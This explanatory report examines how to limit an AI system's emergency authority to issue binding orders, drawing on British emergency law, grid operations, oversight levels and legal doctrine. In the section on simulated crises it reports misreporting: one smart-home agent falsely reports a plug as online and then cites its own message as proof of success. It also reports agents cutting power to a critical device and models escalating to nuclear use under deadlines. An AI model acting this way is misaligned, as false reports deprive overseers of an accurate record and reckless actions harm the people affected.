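# Limiting the emergency authority given to an AI system to issue binding orders

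## What it means to let an AI issue binding orders in an emergency

Emergency authority for an AI system is a legal power to issue orders that people and firms must obey, and it exists only while a declared emergency lasts. A government could grant it, as could a company that runs a power grid or an airport under public licence. The usual argument for it is that some crises require more decisions in a few minutes than the people in a control room can make. There is little or no public record of an AI system holding such a power, so most of the evidence on how to limit it comes from emergency powers held by people and from simpler machines whose signals the public must already obey.

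Whoever grants the authority has to do so in a written delegation instrument, which also states the authority's limits. The instrument should name a responsible officer, a human who answers for what the AI orders and can withdraw its authority.

### Advice, orders and temporary rules

A directive is an order or temporary rule that its recipients have a legal duty to obey. Advice creates no such duty, however urgent its wording. Part 1 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which covers emergency planning, makes this distinction. Councils and other local bodies must "comply with" the regulations that ministers make, but need only "have regard to" ministers' guidance. A council may therefore consider guidance and decide not to follow it, but if it does the same with a regulation, a minister can take it to the High Court.

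A directive can be a single order or a temporary general rule. A single order names the addressee and the act, such as requiring one factory to cut 20 MW until six o'clock. A general rule applies to a class, such as requiring every factory in the northern district to stay below 70 per cent of its normal load until midnight. If a single order is mistaken, it harms one addressee, who knows immediately that it applies to them and can call to object. A mistaken rule harms everyone in the class, including firms whose circumstances the AI never examined, and some of them may not hear of it in time.

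Under Part 2 of the same statute, which contains the emergency powers, ministers can use both forms. They can make general rules, called emergency regulations, and use them to give any "specified person" the power to issue written or oral directions or orders. They can also make disobedience a crime, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison or a fine at level 5 on the standard scale. Software is not a legal person, so an AI probably could not receive this power itself. A minister would have to give it to an official or a company that then acts through the AI.

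### An example: a grid operator short of power

This example and its figures are invented. A grid operator supplies 60 large industrial customers, which together draw 3,000 MW, an average of 50 MW each. When supply falls short, the operator's AI may order customers to cut their consumption by up to 600 MW in total, a fifth of what the group draws, and by no more than half for any one customer. Each order lasts at most 4 hours, and the AI's authority to issue orders ends after 72 hours.

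A typical shortage needs 24 orders within 10 minutes, or one every 25 seconds. If each order cut an average customer's load by the full half allowed, or 25 MW, the cuts would total 600 MW. A typical shortage can therefore bring the AI to its 600 MW limit.

An experienced controller could make any one of the 24 decisions alone. Making them all in ten minutes is difficult, especially as each cut changes what the next one should be. The operator also has to know its fallback capacity, which is the number of decisions per hour its staff could handle once the AI is withdrawn. During those ten minutes, the AI makes decisions at a rate of 144 an hour.

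Many large power users already agree by contract to cuts in their power supply in return for payment. The customers in the example must comply whether or not they agreed beforehand, and the limits on the AI's authority are their main protection.

### Four levels of authority

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys the many published scales of AI autonomy and groups them by what they measure: the tasks an agent can perform, the role it plays towards its user, or the role left to the user. Someone drafting a delegation instrument instead needs a scale that measures what a human has to do before the AI's order becomes binding.

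| Level | How an order becomes binding | If no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI advises | A human decides and issues the order | There is no order |
| 2. The AI issues after approval | The AI prepares the order and a human approves it | The order never takes effect |
| 3. The AI issues subject to a veto window | The AI issues the order and a human has a set time in which to cancel it | The order stands |
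| 4. The AI issues alone | The AI issues the order | The order stands |

The human approval at level 2 is a countersignature. A drafter can also require a countersignature after the AI has issued an order alone, as a condition for the order to stay in effect. With a veto window, the drafter must also choose whether the order binds at once and lapses if someone cancels it, or binds only when the window closes.

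The largest step on the scale is from approval to veto, because under a veto rule an order takes effect even if no human responds. If a telephone call distracts the controller in the example for one minute, under an approval rule two or three cuts do not happen and the shortage gets worse, whereas under a veto rule two or three factories lose up to half their power without any human having looked at the decision. Which outcome is worse depends on whether the grid or the factory has less margin that day, and the drafter has to settle that in advance.

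The two upper levels have counterparts in the engineering literature. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, describes a "human-on-the-loop" mode, in which the system runs by itself while a supervisor can interrupt it, override it or take back control. This is close to a veto window. The paper also describes a fully automated mode without routine human intervention, in which the system still works within safety constraints that people set beforehand and has a fallback if it fails. For any high degree of autonomy, the paper requires that people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time, and that they keep the decisions with the gravest consequences. On this view, an AI that issues orders alone signs each order itself but is still subject to limits.

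One AI can hold different levels of authority for different orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fitting human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The hypothetical operator could let its AI order a cold store to cut its power use by 5 MW without approval, since the store can make up the cooling later, but require approval for any order to a chemical plant that takes two days to restart. The consensus would also let developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This works well for tasks an agent performs every day, but declared emergencies are rare and seldom alike, so an agent would be slow to build a record of reliability in them.

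### Discretion and fixed automation

People already obey some machines. They stop at traffic lights, and on some motorways they follow speed limits that automatic systems adjust to the traffic. This is fixed automation, in which engineers and officials set the rule beforehand and the machine applies it to what it measures. Anyone who knows the rule and the measurement can work out what the machine will do.

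An AI with emergency authority exercises discretion. It chooses whom to order, what to demand and when, and it weighs considerations that no one has reduced to a formula. A fixed scheme for the invented grid might cut every customer's power by the same percentage until supply and demand balance. The AI instead chooses which customers to cut and by how much. There are about 36 quadrillion ways to choose 24 customers out of 60, even before deciding the size of each cut, so officials cannot review every possible outcome in advance. They can review the limits on the AI's choices beforehand and the record of those choices afterwards.

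Fixed automation and AI agents also tend to fail in different ways. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) compares the main weaknesses of three ways of running infrastructure. Manual operation suffers from human error and slow reactions. Automation by fixed rules is brittle and does not recognize cases its designers did not foresee. Control by AI agents is prone to coordination failures and to drift, as the model and the conditions it works in grow apart. The comparison is conceptual and not based on a count of incidents, but it gives a reason not to read too much into the public's long experience with fixed automation. That experience shows that people will accept a binding signal from a machine when the rule behind it is public and stable, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that decides case by case.

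British emergency law lists the power to exercise a discretion separately from the power to give directions or orders. Ministers may confer either one when they give someone a function under emergency regulations. A delegation instrument can also separate the two, letting an AI system issue binding orders by a fixed formula while people make every judgement. That limited authority may be enough in some emergencies.

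### How one statute limits emergency powers

*Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes emergency powers as those that let a government respond quickly by making regulations without an act of parliament, setting aside duties it would normally have to fulfil, and doing things it would normally have no right to do. Legislators who write such laws, like the drafter of an AI's authority, must give someone enough power to act quickly and then stop that power from growing or outlasting its purpose. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets four limits on emergency powers: a trigger, a scope limit, a countersignature and a sunset clause.

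The trigger is the set of conditions that must be met before anyone can use the authority. Section 21 sets three: an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; new provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it; and the need must be urgent. The definition of an emergency is broad and includes a disruption of the energy supply that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The necessity test is stricter. When ministers already have a suitable power under another law, new regulations count as necessary if, for example, using that power would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

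Normally the monarch makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal act on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if arranging an Order would cause serious delay. In both cases section 20(5) requires the regulations to begin with a statement by the person making them. The statement must specify the nature of the emergency and declare that the section 21 conditions are met, that the regulations contain only appropriate provision, that their effect is in due proportion to the emergency, and that they are compatible with the European human rights convention. The legal test is whether that person is "satisfied" on each point, which leaves a good deal to personal judgement, but the person is responsible for that judgement and must put it in writing from the start. An AI could draft such a statement but could not answer for it before a court or a parliament, so this part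 of the model supports leaving the statement to the responsible officer.

A scope limit restricts the subjects, people or area that directives may cover, or the size or speed of the changes they may make. Under section 22, emergency regulations can do anything an act of parliament could do, including confiscating property without compensation and banning travel. Section 23 limits this power. The regulations must name the regions where they apply, and ministers may not use them to conscript people, prohibit strikes or alter criminal procedure. The only offences they can create are disobeying the regulations or a direction or order given under them, and obstructing someone who is carrying them out.

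Ministers also may not use the regulations to amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or Part 2 itself. The bar on amending Part 2 protects all the other limits, because a minister who could rewrite Part 2 could extend the 30-day limit to 300 days. An AI needs the same bar. Its delegation instrument should say that no directive can change the instrument, and its engineers should make sure that the AI cannot alter the software setting that holds the 600 MW ceiling. The British model limits the size of a measure and the speed of a change only by the words "in due proportion". Ministers and judges can argue over what those words mean, but a control system needs a numerical limit for both size and speed.

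Parliament provides the countersignature. Under section 27, a minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The Houses can also end the regulations early or change them. If Parliament is not due back within five days, it must return within that time. On the four-level scale, the minister can issue the regulations alone but needs approval afterwards to keep them in force. Under a veto window, the regulations would stay in force if Parliament did nothing.

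A sunset clause ends a directive, or the authority itself, at a fixed time unless someone acts to renew it. Section 26 ends emergency regulations 30 days after a minister makes them, or sooner if they name an earlier date. The return to ordinary rules and ordinary human decision is called reversion. Under this statute, reversion is not retroactive. Sections 26 and 27 both preserve the effect of anything done under the regulations before they ended, so a demolition that was lawful on day 12 remains lawful after the regulations lapse. Both sections also allow new regulations, so the 30-day limit applies to each set of regulations and not to the emergency as a whole. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) records the minister defending this loophole against a proposed 90-day cap.

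The statute's structure fits the invented grid better than its timing. The AI's authority lasts 72 hours, a tenth of the statute's 30 days. If the operator copied the seven-day approval rule, the AI's authority would end four days before anyone had to vote on it, and every order would expire even sooner. Any human check on 24 orders issued in 10 minutes has to work within minutes or apply to the limits rather than the individual orders.

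A more serious weakness of the British model as evidence is that the emergency powers in Part 2 have never been used, as the Cabinet Office's consultation *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirms. Governments have preferred emergency laws written for one sector, such as energy or water. Parliament has already examined those laws, and the people who must apply them know them. The Institute for Government counts 12 times that governments invoked the predecessor statute, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, always during industrial action and for the last time in 1973.

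UK ministers did not use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 during the 2020 pandemic, though it seemed written for such an emergency. They relied instead on a 1984 public health law and a new act passed for the purpose. The Institute for Government links that choice to Part 2's strict limits, which make it a last resort, end regulations after 30 days and require repeated votes. Under the 1984 law's urgent procedure, lockdown rules took effect before Parliament had debated them, and Parliament then had 28 days to approve them. The UK's Covid inquiry has since recommended reviewing Part 2 to see whether it could serve as an interim framework early in a serious emergency.

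Drafters can learn from this that tight limits on an emergency power protect no one if the people in charge can use a less restricted power instead. The hypothetical operator could do this informally, by keeping the AI as an adviser on paper while staff issue all its recommendations as orders.

### Where AI stands in control rooms and crisis management

In late 2026, AI in grid control rooms mostly advises. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the most detailed account, which covers the California grid operator, also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Each day, power companies send the operator more than 500 new requests to take generating plant out of service and about 200 for transmission lines. Reviewing one day's requests takes analysts a combined 40 hours or so. A group of AI agents now analyses over 500 next-day requests each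 night in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the staff arrive. The reviewers see the evidence and still make the final decisions.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and the account gives times but no error rates. Even so, about one request per second is far faster than the one order every 25 seconds in the invented example, so speed is no longer the obstacle. But a reviewer can correct an overnight report in the morning, while a factory that has lost half its power cannot wait that long.

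Britain comes a little closer to having an AI issue directives. Its national system operator, NESO, is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, on an optimiser to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The AI would help to shape instructions to other companies. A conference presentation published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, still describes the wider programme as decision support and better situational awareness for operators, which leaves the decision with people.

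Other projects divide the work in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations. In Europe, Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs technical studies across several control-room programs and briefs the operator on the results. A researcher behind GridMind, an experimental assistant at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, says it "doesn't replace operators".

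One reason for caution is record-keeping. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven or unauditable AI outputs are holding back wider use in the industry. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is a nuisance when the system only gives advice, but close to disqualifying when it issues orders, because a customer who challenges an order in court will ask for that record. Data quality is another concern. At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead AI agents to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

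The people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many foresaw a move towards supervision from outside the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start, followed by an incremental release as confidence grows. These are opinions from a small group, but some operators may move in this way from approving an AI's actions to vetoing them, without ever formally deciding to.

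*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example of good oversight, in which controllers may override or ignore the AI's recommendations and switch off a system that malfunctions. There is less evidence on crisis management outside control rooms, and no government is publicly known to let an AI issue binding orders in a flood, a fire or an evacuation. In England and Wales, local resilience forums are the partnerships that coordinate the local response to such events, but the Cabinet Office points out that they have no power to direct even their own members. An AI working for a forum could only advise, because the forum has no binding authority to pass on.

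## Deciding whether an AI should hold the authority at all

A government or operator considering emergency authority for an AI should first find out whether its own people have time to make the decisions. If they do not, it should check whether a simple machine applying a rule written in advance would work as well as an AI that decides case by case. Last, it should check whether the law allows software to make such decisions. This sequence saves effort because an operator can time its control room in an exercise, while changing the law may take years.

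### Comparing the time before harm with the time people need

The time-budget test adds up how long a human control room would need to notice a problem, decide what to order, send the orders and wait for the recipients to carry them out. It then compares the total with the time between the first reliable warning of a crisis and serious harm.

Deciding is often the bottleneck, because the time it takes grows with the number of orders. If a crisis needs n orders, each order takes d minutes to decide, and c controllers share the work, the decisions take n × d / c minutes. The invented grid operator has ten minutes to issue 24 orders. If each decision takes two minutes, one controller would need 48 minutes and would issue only five in time. Five controllers could barely issue all 24 in time, and each would be working on a grid that the other four were changing.

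The operator can also reduce the number of decisions. If it sorts its customers into groups of five beforehand and cuts whole groups, 24 orders become five decisions, which one controller can make in ten minutes. But a group may include a plant that a controller deciding more carefully would have spared. An operator should try remedies like this in an exercise before it concludes that only an AI is fast enough.

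| Time before harm | Who or what can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a few seconds | Fixed protective devices | Relays that disconnect customers when grid frequency falls |
| A few seconds to about an hour | Possibly an AI, if the crisis needs many separate orders | 24 cuts in ten minutes |
| More than about an hour | People, with an AI as adviser | Asking a cold power station to start up |

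These boundaries are rough. At the lower end, an AI that issues orders is no help, because nobody can read and obey an order within two seconds; only a device that acts directly on equipment is quick enough. At the upper end, the number of orders can matter more than the hours available. Issuing 10,000 separate evacuation orders in the six hours before a flood would mean 28 a minute, though officials would normally issue one general rule for a whole district instead.

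### Automatic load shedding

Europe's power grids already rely on machines to respond to the shortest crises. The grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which falls when a large power station fails. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect themselves and the whole system can go dark. To prevent this, relays measure the frequency and automatically disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding.

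The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires the relays in continental Europe to disconnect 5 per cent of national load at 49 Hz and a total of 45 per cent by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10 per cent each. The target rises in a straight line between those two points. At 48.5 Hz it is 25 per cent, and the actual figure may differ from it by up to 7 percentage points either way. Operators must avoid deliberately adding delay to the time that the relays and circuit breakers need.

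This is fixed automation. Officials settled the thresholds years earlier, and no human approves the disconnections as they happen.

For slower problems, the European Commission's regulation gives grid operators powers that people exercise. An operator may instruct certain large grid users to hold their power at a set level, and they must comply without undue delay and stay there until told otherwise. The operator may also disconnect them, but must then send the regulator a report within 30 days explaining why and how it did so and what the effects were. A drafter in Europe may therefore find that the power to issue binding orders for cuts already exists, and that the only new question is whether an AI may use it.

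### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power in this blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, two experts from grid operators outside the affected area led the panel. The times below come from the media briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the full report.

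| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage begins to vary significantly |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them, but their measures raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect across five provinces |
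| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. That was too little time for a control room to issue useful orders or for a factory to obey an order from an AI.

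Fixed load-shedding devices did act within those seconds and worked as designed, but they could not stop the collapse. They were designed for falling frequency, and this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Lightly loaded lines were among the causes of the high voltage, so disconnecting customers was unlikely to lower it. The AI in the invented example can only order customers to use less power, so it would have had no useful order to give.

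A faster decision might have helped in the preceding minutes. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, which lower the voltage when staff connect them. Staff had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and by 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. The operators did not have enough time to switch them by hand. The panel proposed controlling the reactors automatically, which requires neither an AI nor any order to a customer.

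The Spanish operator also asked others for help that morning. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), Portugal's operator agreed to reduce the flow of power between the countries, but not before 12:45. The quickest thermal power station available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and began only minutes before the collapse. A binding order might have brought forward the Portuguese change, but it could not have shortened the warm-up. An AI that had spotted the danger at 10:30 could have advised people to start the plant. They would have had about half an hour to consider the advice, because a plant that began warming up by 11:00 would have been ready shortly before the collapse.

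The investigation of this blackout supports better automatic equipment and earlier preparation rather than putting an AI in command of the grid. But the blackout is only one event, and an AI would be better suited to a supply shortage that builds over ten minutes, as in the invented example.

### Whether a rule written in advance would do as well

The simplest rule for the invented grid would cut every customer by 20 per cent. That yields 600 MW, the most the AI may order, and requires no judgement during the emergency. But some industrial processes cannot run at 80 per cent and would have to stop altogether. A better rule would use a ranked list, which staff would update each morning using customers' reports of that day's production. In a shortage, a program would work down the list until it had cut enough. An AI could help prepare the list, and people would have hours to check it.

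The operator can compare such a list with an AI by testing both on past shortages. It should look at the worst results as well as the average, and grant discretion only if the AI does clearly better. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, ran a similar comparison on a related task. After a fault in a local grid, an operator can reconnect many customers by switching them to neighbouring lines, provided those lines do not overload. They gave this task to five small open language models in 800 simulated cases, each with five versions of the available information, from complete to badly degraded.

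The score, called regret, compares the cost of the outage under the model's decisions (C) with the lowest cost that a search could find (C*) and the cost of doing nothing (C0):

regret = (C − C*) / (C0 − C*)

On a scale where 0 matches the best known plan and 1 is no better than doing nothing, the best language model averaged 0.089 with noisy reports. An idealized version of conventional restoration software averaged 0.054, and a simple method that always takes the most useful next step averaged 0.060.

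An operator could not have known from a model's typical performance how badly it would sometimes fail. Every model matched the best plan in at least half of its attempts, but in the worst 5 per cent each had a regret of at least 0.81, which left customers little better off than if nobody had acted. A safety check outside the models blocked 15,706 proposed actions, of which 96.4 per cent would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The models had between 3 and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, which may do much better.

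The main argument for discretion is that rules fail when events differ from what their writers imagined, as the load-shedding rules did in Spain. An AI might recognize that a problem is new and respond to it. This helps only if the AI is allowed to order the right response, and allowing it more kinds of orders also gives it more ways to do harm. The case for discretion is stronger in a familiar kind of emergency where each customer's circumstances matter and change by the hour, so that even a list made that morning is out of date.

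### How language models decide in simulated crises

Experiments with simulated crises give some idea of how language models use discretion. The experiments below did not use the strongest models of late 2026 or involve real orders to real people. They are most useful for showing what an operator should test before relying on a model.

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) is the study closest to the grid example. It tested nine models on managing a simulated home before, during and after a power cut, with no warning, one hour's warning or four hours' warning, over 810 trials. With the original instructions, the best models repaired more than 90 per cent of the faults caused by the power cut, while the weakest repaired 20 per cent.

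The researchers then used an automatic method to improve the instructions. With the new instructions, six of the nine models kept more charge in the household's electric car but supplied less power to critical devices. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best performers, met 62 per cent of critical demand, down from 84 per cent, while the charge left in the car rose from 20 to 28 per cent. Rewriting an AI's instructions can therefore change whom it protects, even if its formal authority stays the same.

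Some individual failures were more troubling. One model switched off a refrigerator labelled as critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a false message that the plug was online and then used that message as proof that it had solved the problem. If an AI did the same with a factory's meter, it would corrupt the record its supervisors rely on.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how AI models behave under deadlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine without a stated deadline and twelve with one. Payne rated actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest-rated action in each game had a median rating of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

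The deadlines came with different scenarios, so part of this change may have had other causes. They also limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. The result still matters because an AI with emergency authority will always work against a deadline. An operator that has tested its AI only in calm conditions may know little about how the AI will behave in a crisis.

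The largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested how consistently eight models responded to scenarios about nuclear policy. It expanded 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered each prompt five times. In scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

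The setup encouraged some of this variation, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers more random. They also had no human answers for comparison, and human experts might disagree with one another just as often. But inconsistency is itself a problem in an AI that issues binding orders, because two factories in the same position could receive different orders and no one could explain the difference to a court.

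The models' choices also depended on which country was deciding. On average they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when North Korea had to decide and in 10 per cent when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The grid operator could run a similar check by swapping its customers' names in old cases and seeing whether the orders change.

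### Whether the law lets software hold the power

In many legal systems, someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on unless the law that granted it allows this. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot hold such a power in its own name. The law can instead treat the AI as an official's instrument, so that its orders count as the official's own, or a statute can give the AI's output legal force.

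US courts distinguish between an agency delegating decisions to its own staff and delegating them to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court presumed that the first is allowed but the second requires authorization from Congress. It is unclear whether an AI is more like staff or an outsider, especially if a private company built and runs it.

The US Supreme Court has also limited the public power that private bodies may exercise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company estimates how much money the Federal Communications Commission needs to collect. The majority found that the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions. Under the commission's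 rules, the estimates count as approved if it takes no action for 14 days, which amounts to a veto window. The judgment therefore offers some support for a veto window over an AI's orders, but only where a public body has real control, which would be much harder to show if officials had 25 seconds to veto an order.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The ranked list could meet these conditions if a statute authorized it, but an AI that chooses among customers could not, because that involves discretion. A new statute for the energy sector could make an exception. Section 35a applies only to public authorities, so it may not cover a private grid operator.

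In Australia, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised doubts about whether a computer's output is a decision. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on a tax debt in return for a lump sum. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of three judges held that the letter did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision. The third judge dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation.

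Under the majority's reasoning, a factory could argue that an order from an AI acting alone has no legal force. But a court might use the same reasoning to find that the factory has no decision to challenge. Australia's Migration Act avoids this problem by treating a computer's decisions as the minister's own, and a drafter could do the same.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates the AI system itself, and classes it as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. This probably covers the invented example. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It does not require a human to approve every order, but an operator would struggle to show effective oversight of an AI that issues an order every 25 seconds with no human check.

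The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this class of system, until December 2027 at the latest, so a drafter needs to check which date is now in force.

### Whether administrative law can accommodate machine decisions

Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies could lawfully use machine learning to decide individual cases and even to make rules. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide how that power is used. They reasoned that a machine-learning system needs a mathematical goal, so officials who use one must state their aim more precisely than most statutes do. They also saw less danger in delegating to an algorithm than to a private company, because an algorithm has no financial interest in the result. If officials choose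 the goal and control how the system works, it is more like a measuring instrument than a rival holder of public power.

This argument fits a program with an exact goal, such as minimizing the cost of an outage, better than it fits a language model. The scoring formula in *FLARE*, for instance, gives industrial customers three times the weight of residential ones, and a legislature could debate that figure. But the language models in that experiment followed instructions in ordinary words instead of minimizing the formula, and their behaviour changed with the wording. An official who tells a language model to share cuts fairly leaves the meaning of fairness to the model. The comparison with a measuring instrument is also weaker when the AI issues orders alone, because no official decides whether to act on the reading.

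Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares delegating power to AIs with delegating it to government agencies. Legislatures already give power to agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from their purpose. Administrative law limits that risk even when judges cannot assess the technical merits of a decision. Legislatures grant power for specific purposes and may keep some questions for themselves. Agencies have to give their true reasons, consider the whole record and hear from those affected. Caputo suggests similar requirements for the use of AI in AI governance, and would leave certain decisions, such as setting critical risk thresholds, to humans or to AIs under close human direction.

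These lessons apply only partly to emergencies. No one can consult 24 factories in ten minutes, so the operator would have to consult them when it writes the delegation instrument. Courts also act too slowly to correct most individual orders, since each expires within four hours. A judge could still award compensation or declare the whole arrangement unlawful.

The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer to an AI. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any order, but the explanation may not describe what led to the order. Caputo points to techniques that examine a model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning, and hopes they could eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. Until these techniques are reliable, the operator should keep a record of the data the AI received and the order it issued, which auditors can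 check without relying on the AI's explanation.

### Objections to ceding decisions to machines

Some people would object to giving an AI power over others even if it passed all these tests. The wider dispute became public in November 2026, when Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand decisions to superintelligent AI and often think they should. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea of surrendering human free will and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

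Emergency authority falls between performing a task and governing. Cutting 600 MW is a task with a clear end, but an AI that does it by giving orders to others is also governing to a small degree. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding how much authority to give an AI than for deciding whether to give it any. A grid operator's AI that cuts power for four hours is close to the driving example, whereas a ministry's AI that could order people to leave their homes, close businesses and requisition vehicles would be much closer to governing.

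War is an early example of the pressure to delegate. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024) that a state that lets an autonomous system start hostilities may in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks notes that President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that later presidents let the military launch some cyber operations without presidential approval. Such delegations can weaken civilian command, lead to acts the president did not intend and make it unclear who made the decision. The last problem is likely to be worse with an AI, which is one reason to name a responsible officer before an emergency starts.

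In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) warns that AI could greatly enlarge the power of the US president. He argues that emergency powers used to be limited because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI may make threats constant, and the systems a government builds for one crisis stay in place for the next. Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI may soon help determine what counts as an emergency. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force in the United States, and the courts usually defer to the president once one exists.

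This argument is a forecast, and its examples of AI in a crisis are hypothetical. Rozenshtein also believes that governments should use AI, and has more confidence in the diagnosis than in the proposed remedies, which include limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days. Rozenshtein nevertheless identifies a drawback that the time-budget test misses. A shortage of staff restrains anyone who issues orders by hand, and an AI removes that restraint. If the invented operator declared an emergency twice a year when controllers had to make every cut themselves, and ten times a year once an AI could do it, its customers could be worse off even if the AI made every decision better than the controllers would have.

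## Placing the AI in the chain of command

A government or operator that decides to grant an AI emergency authority must then settle who directs the AI, whom the AI may direct, and whose order stands when the AI and a person disagree. US emergency services have decades of experience placing human commanders in a chain of command. The best evidence on disagreements between people and machines comes from aviation. In 2002, one crew received opposite instructions from a controller and a collision-avoidance system and had no clear rule for choosing between them.

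### The incident command system

US fire agencies developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after California wildfires in which agencies with different structures and vocabularies struggled to work together. Police, ambulance and public health services now use it too. One person, the incident commander, runs the response and answers to the official who granted the authority.

That official is usually an agency head or an elected leader. In private industry, the chief executive holds the same authority, according to *Lesson 3 Overview*, part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) training. The chief executive of the invented grid operator would therefore sign the AI's delegation instrument. *Lesson 3*, a FEMA page on delegation, adds that an official can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the operator could not excuse a harmful order by blaming the AI.

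FEMA's *Delegation of Authority* lists three ways in which a commander's authority ends: the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or a superior removes the commander for just cause. The just-cause requirement protects a person from arbitrary dismissal. An AI needs no such protection, so the responsible officer should be able to withdraw its authority without giving a reason.

FEMA's introduction to the national system, also titled *Lesson 3*, covers the rules that apply once someone is in command. Under unity of command, each person reports to only one supervisor, which prevents conflicting instructions. This rule suits those who receive an AI's orders well, because a factory should never have to choose between two active orders from the same operator.

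The limit on span of control needs more adjustment. FEMA's guideline is about five subordinates per supervisor. An AI can easily send orders to 60 customers, but the responsible officer, like any lone controller, could review only about five of the 24 orders in a typical shortage. The limit should therefore apply to the number of AI systems one officer oversees, which should be one until the operator has evidence from exercises that an officer can oversee more.

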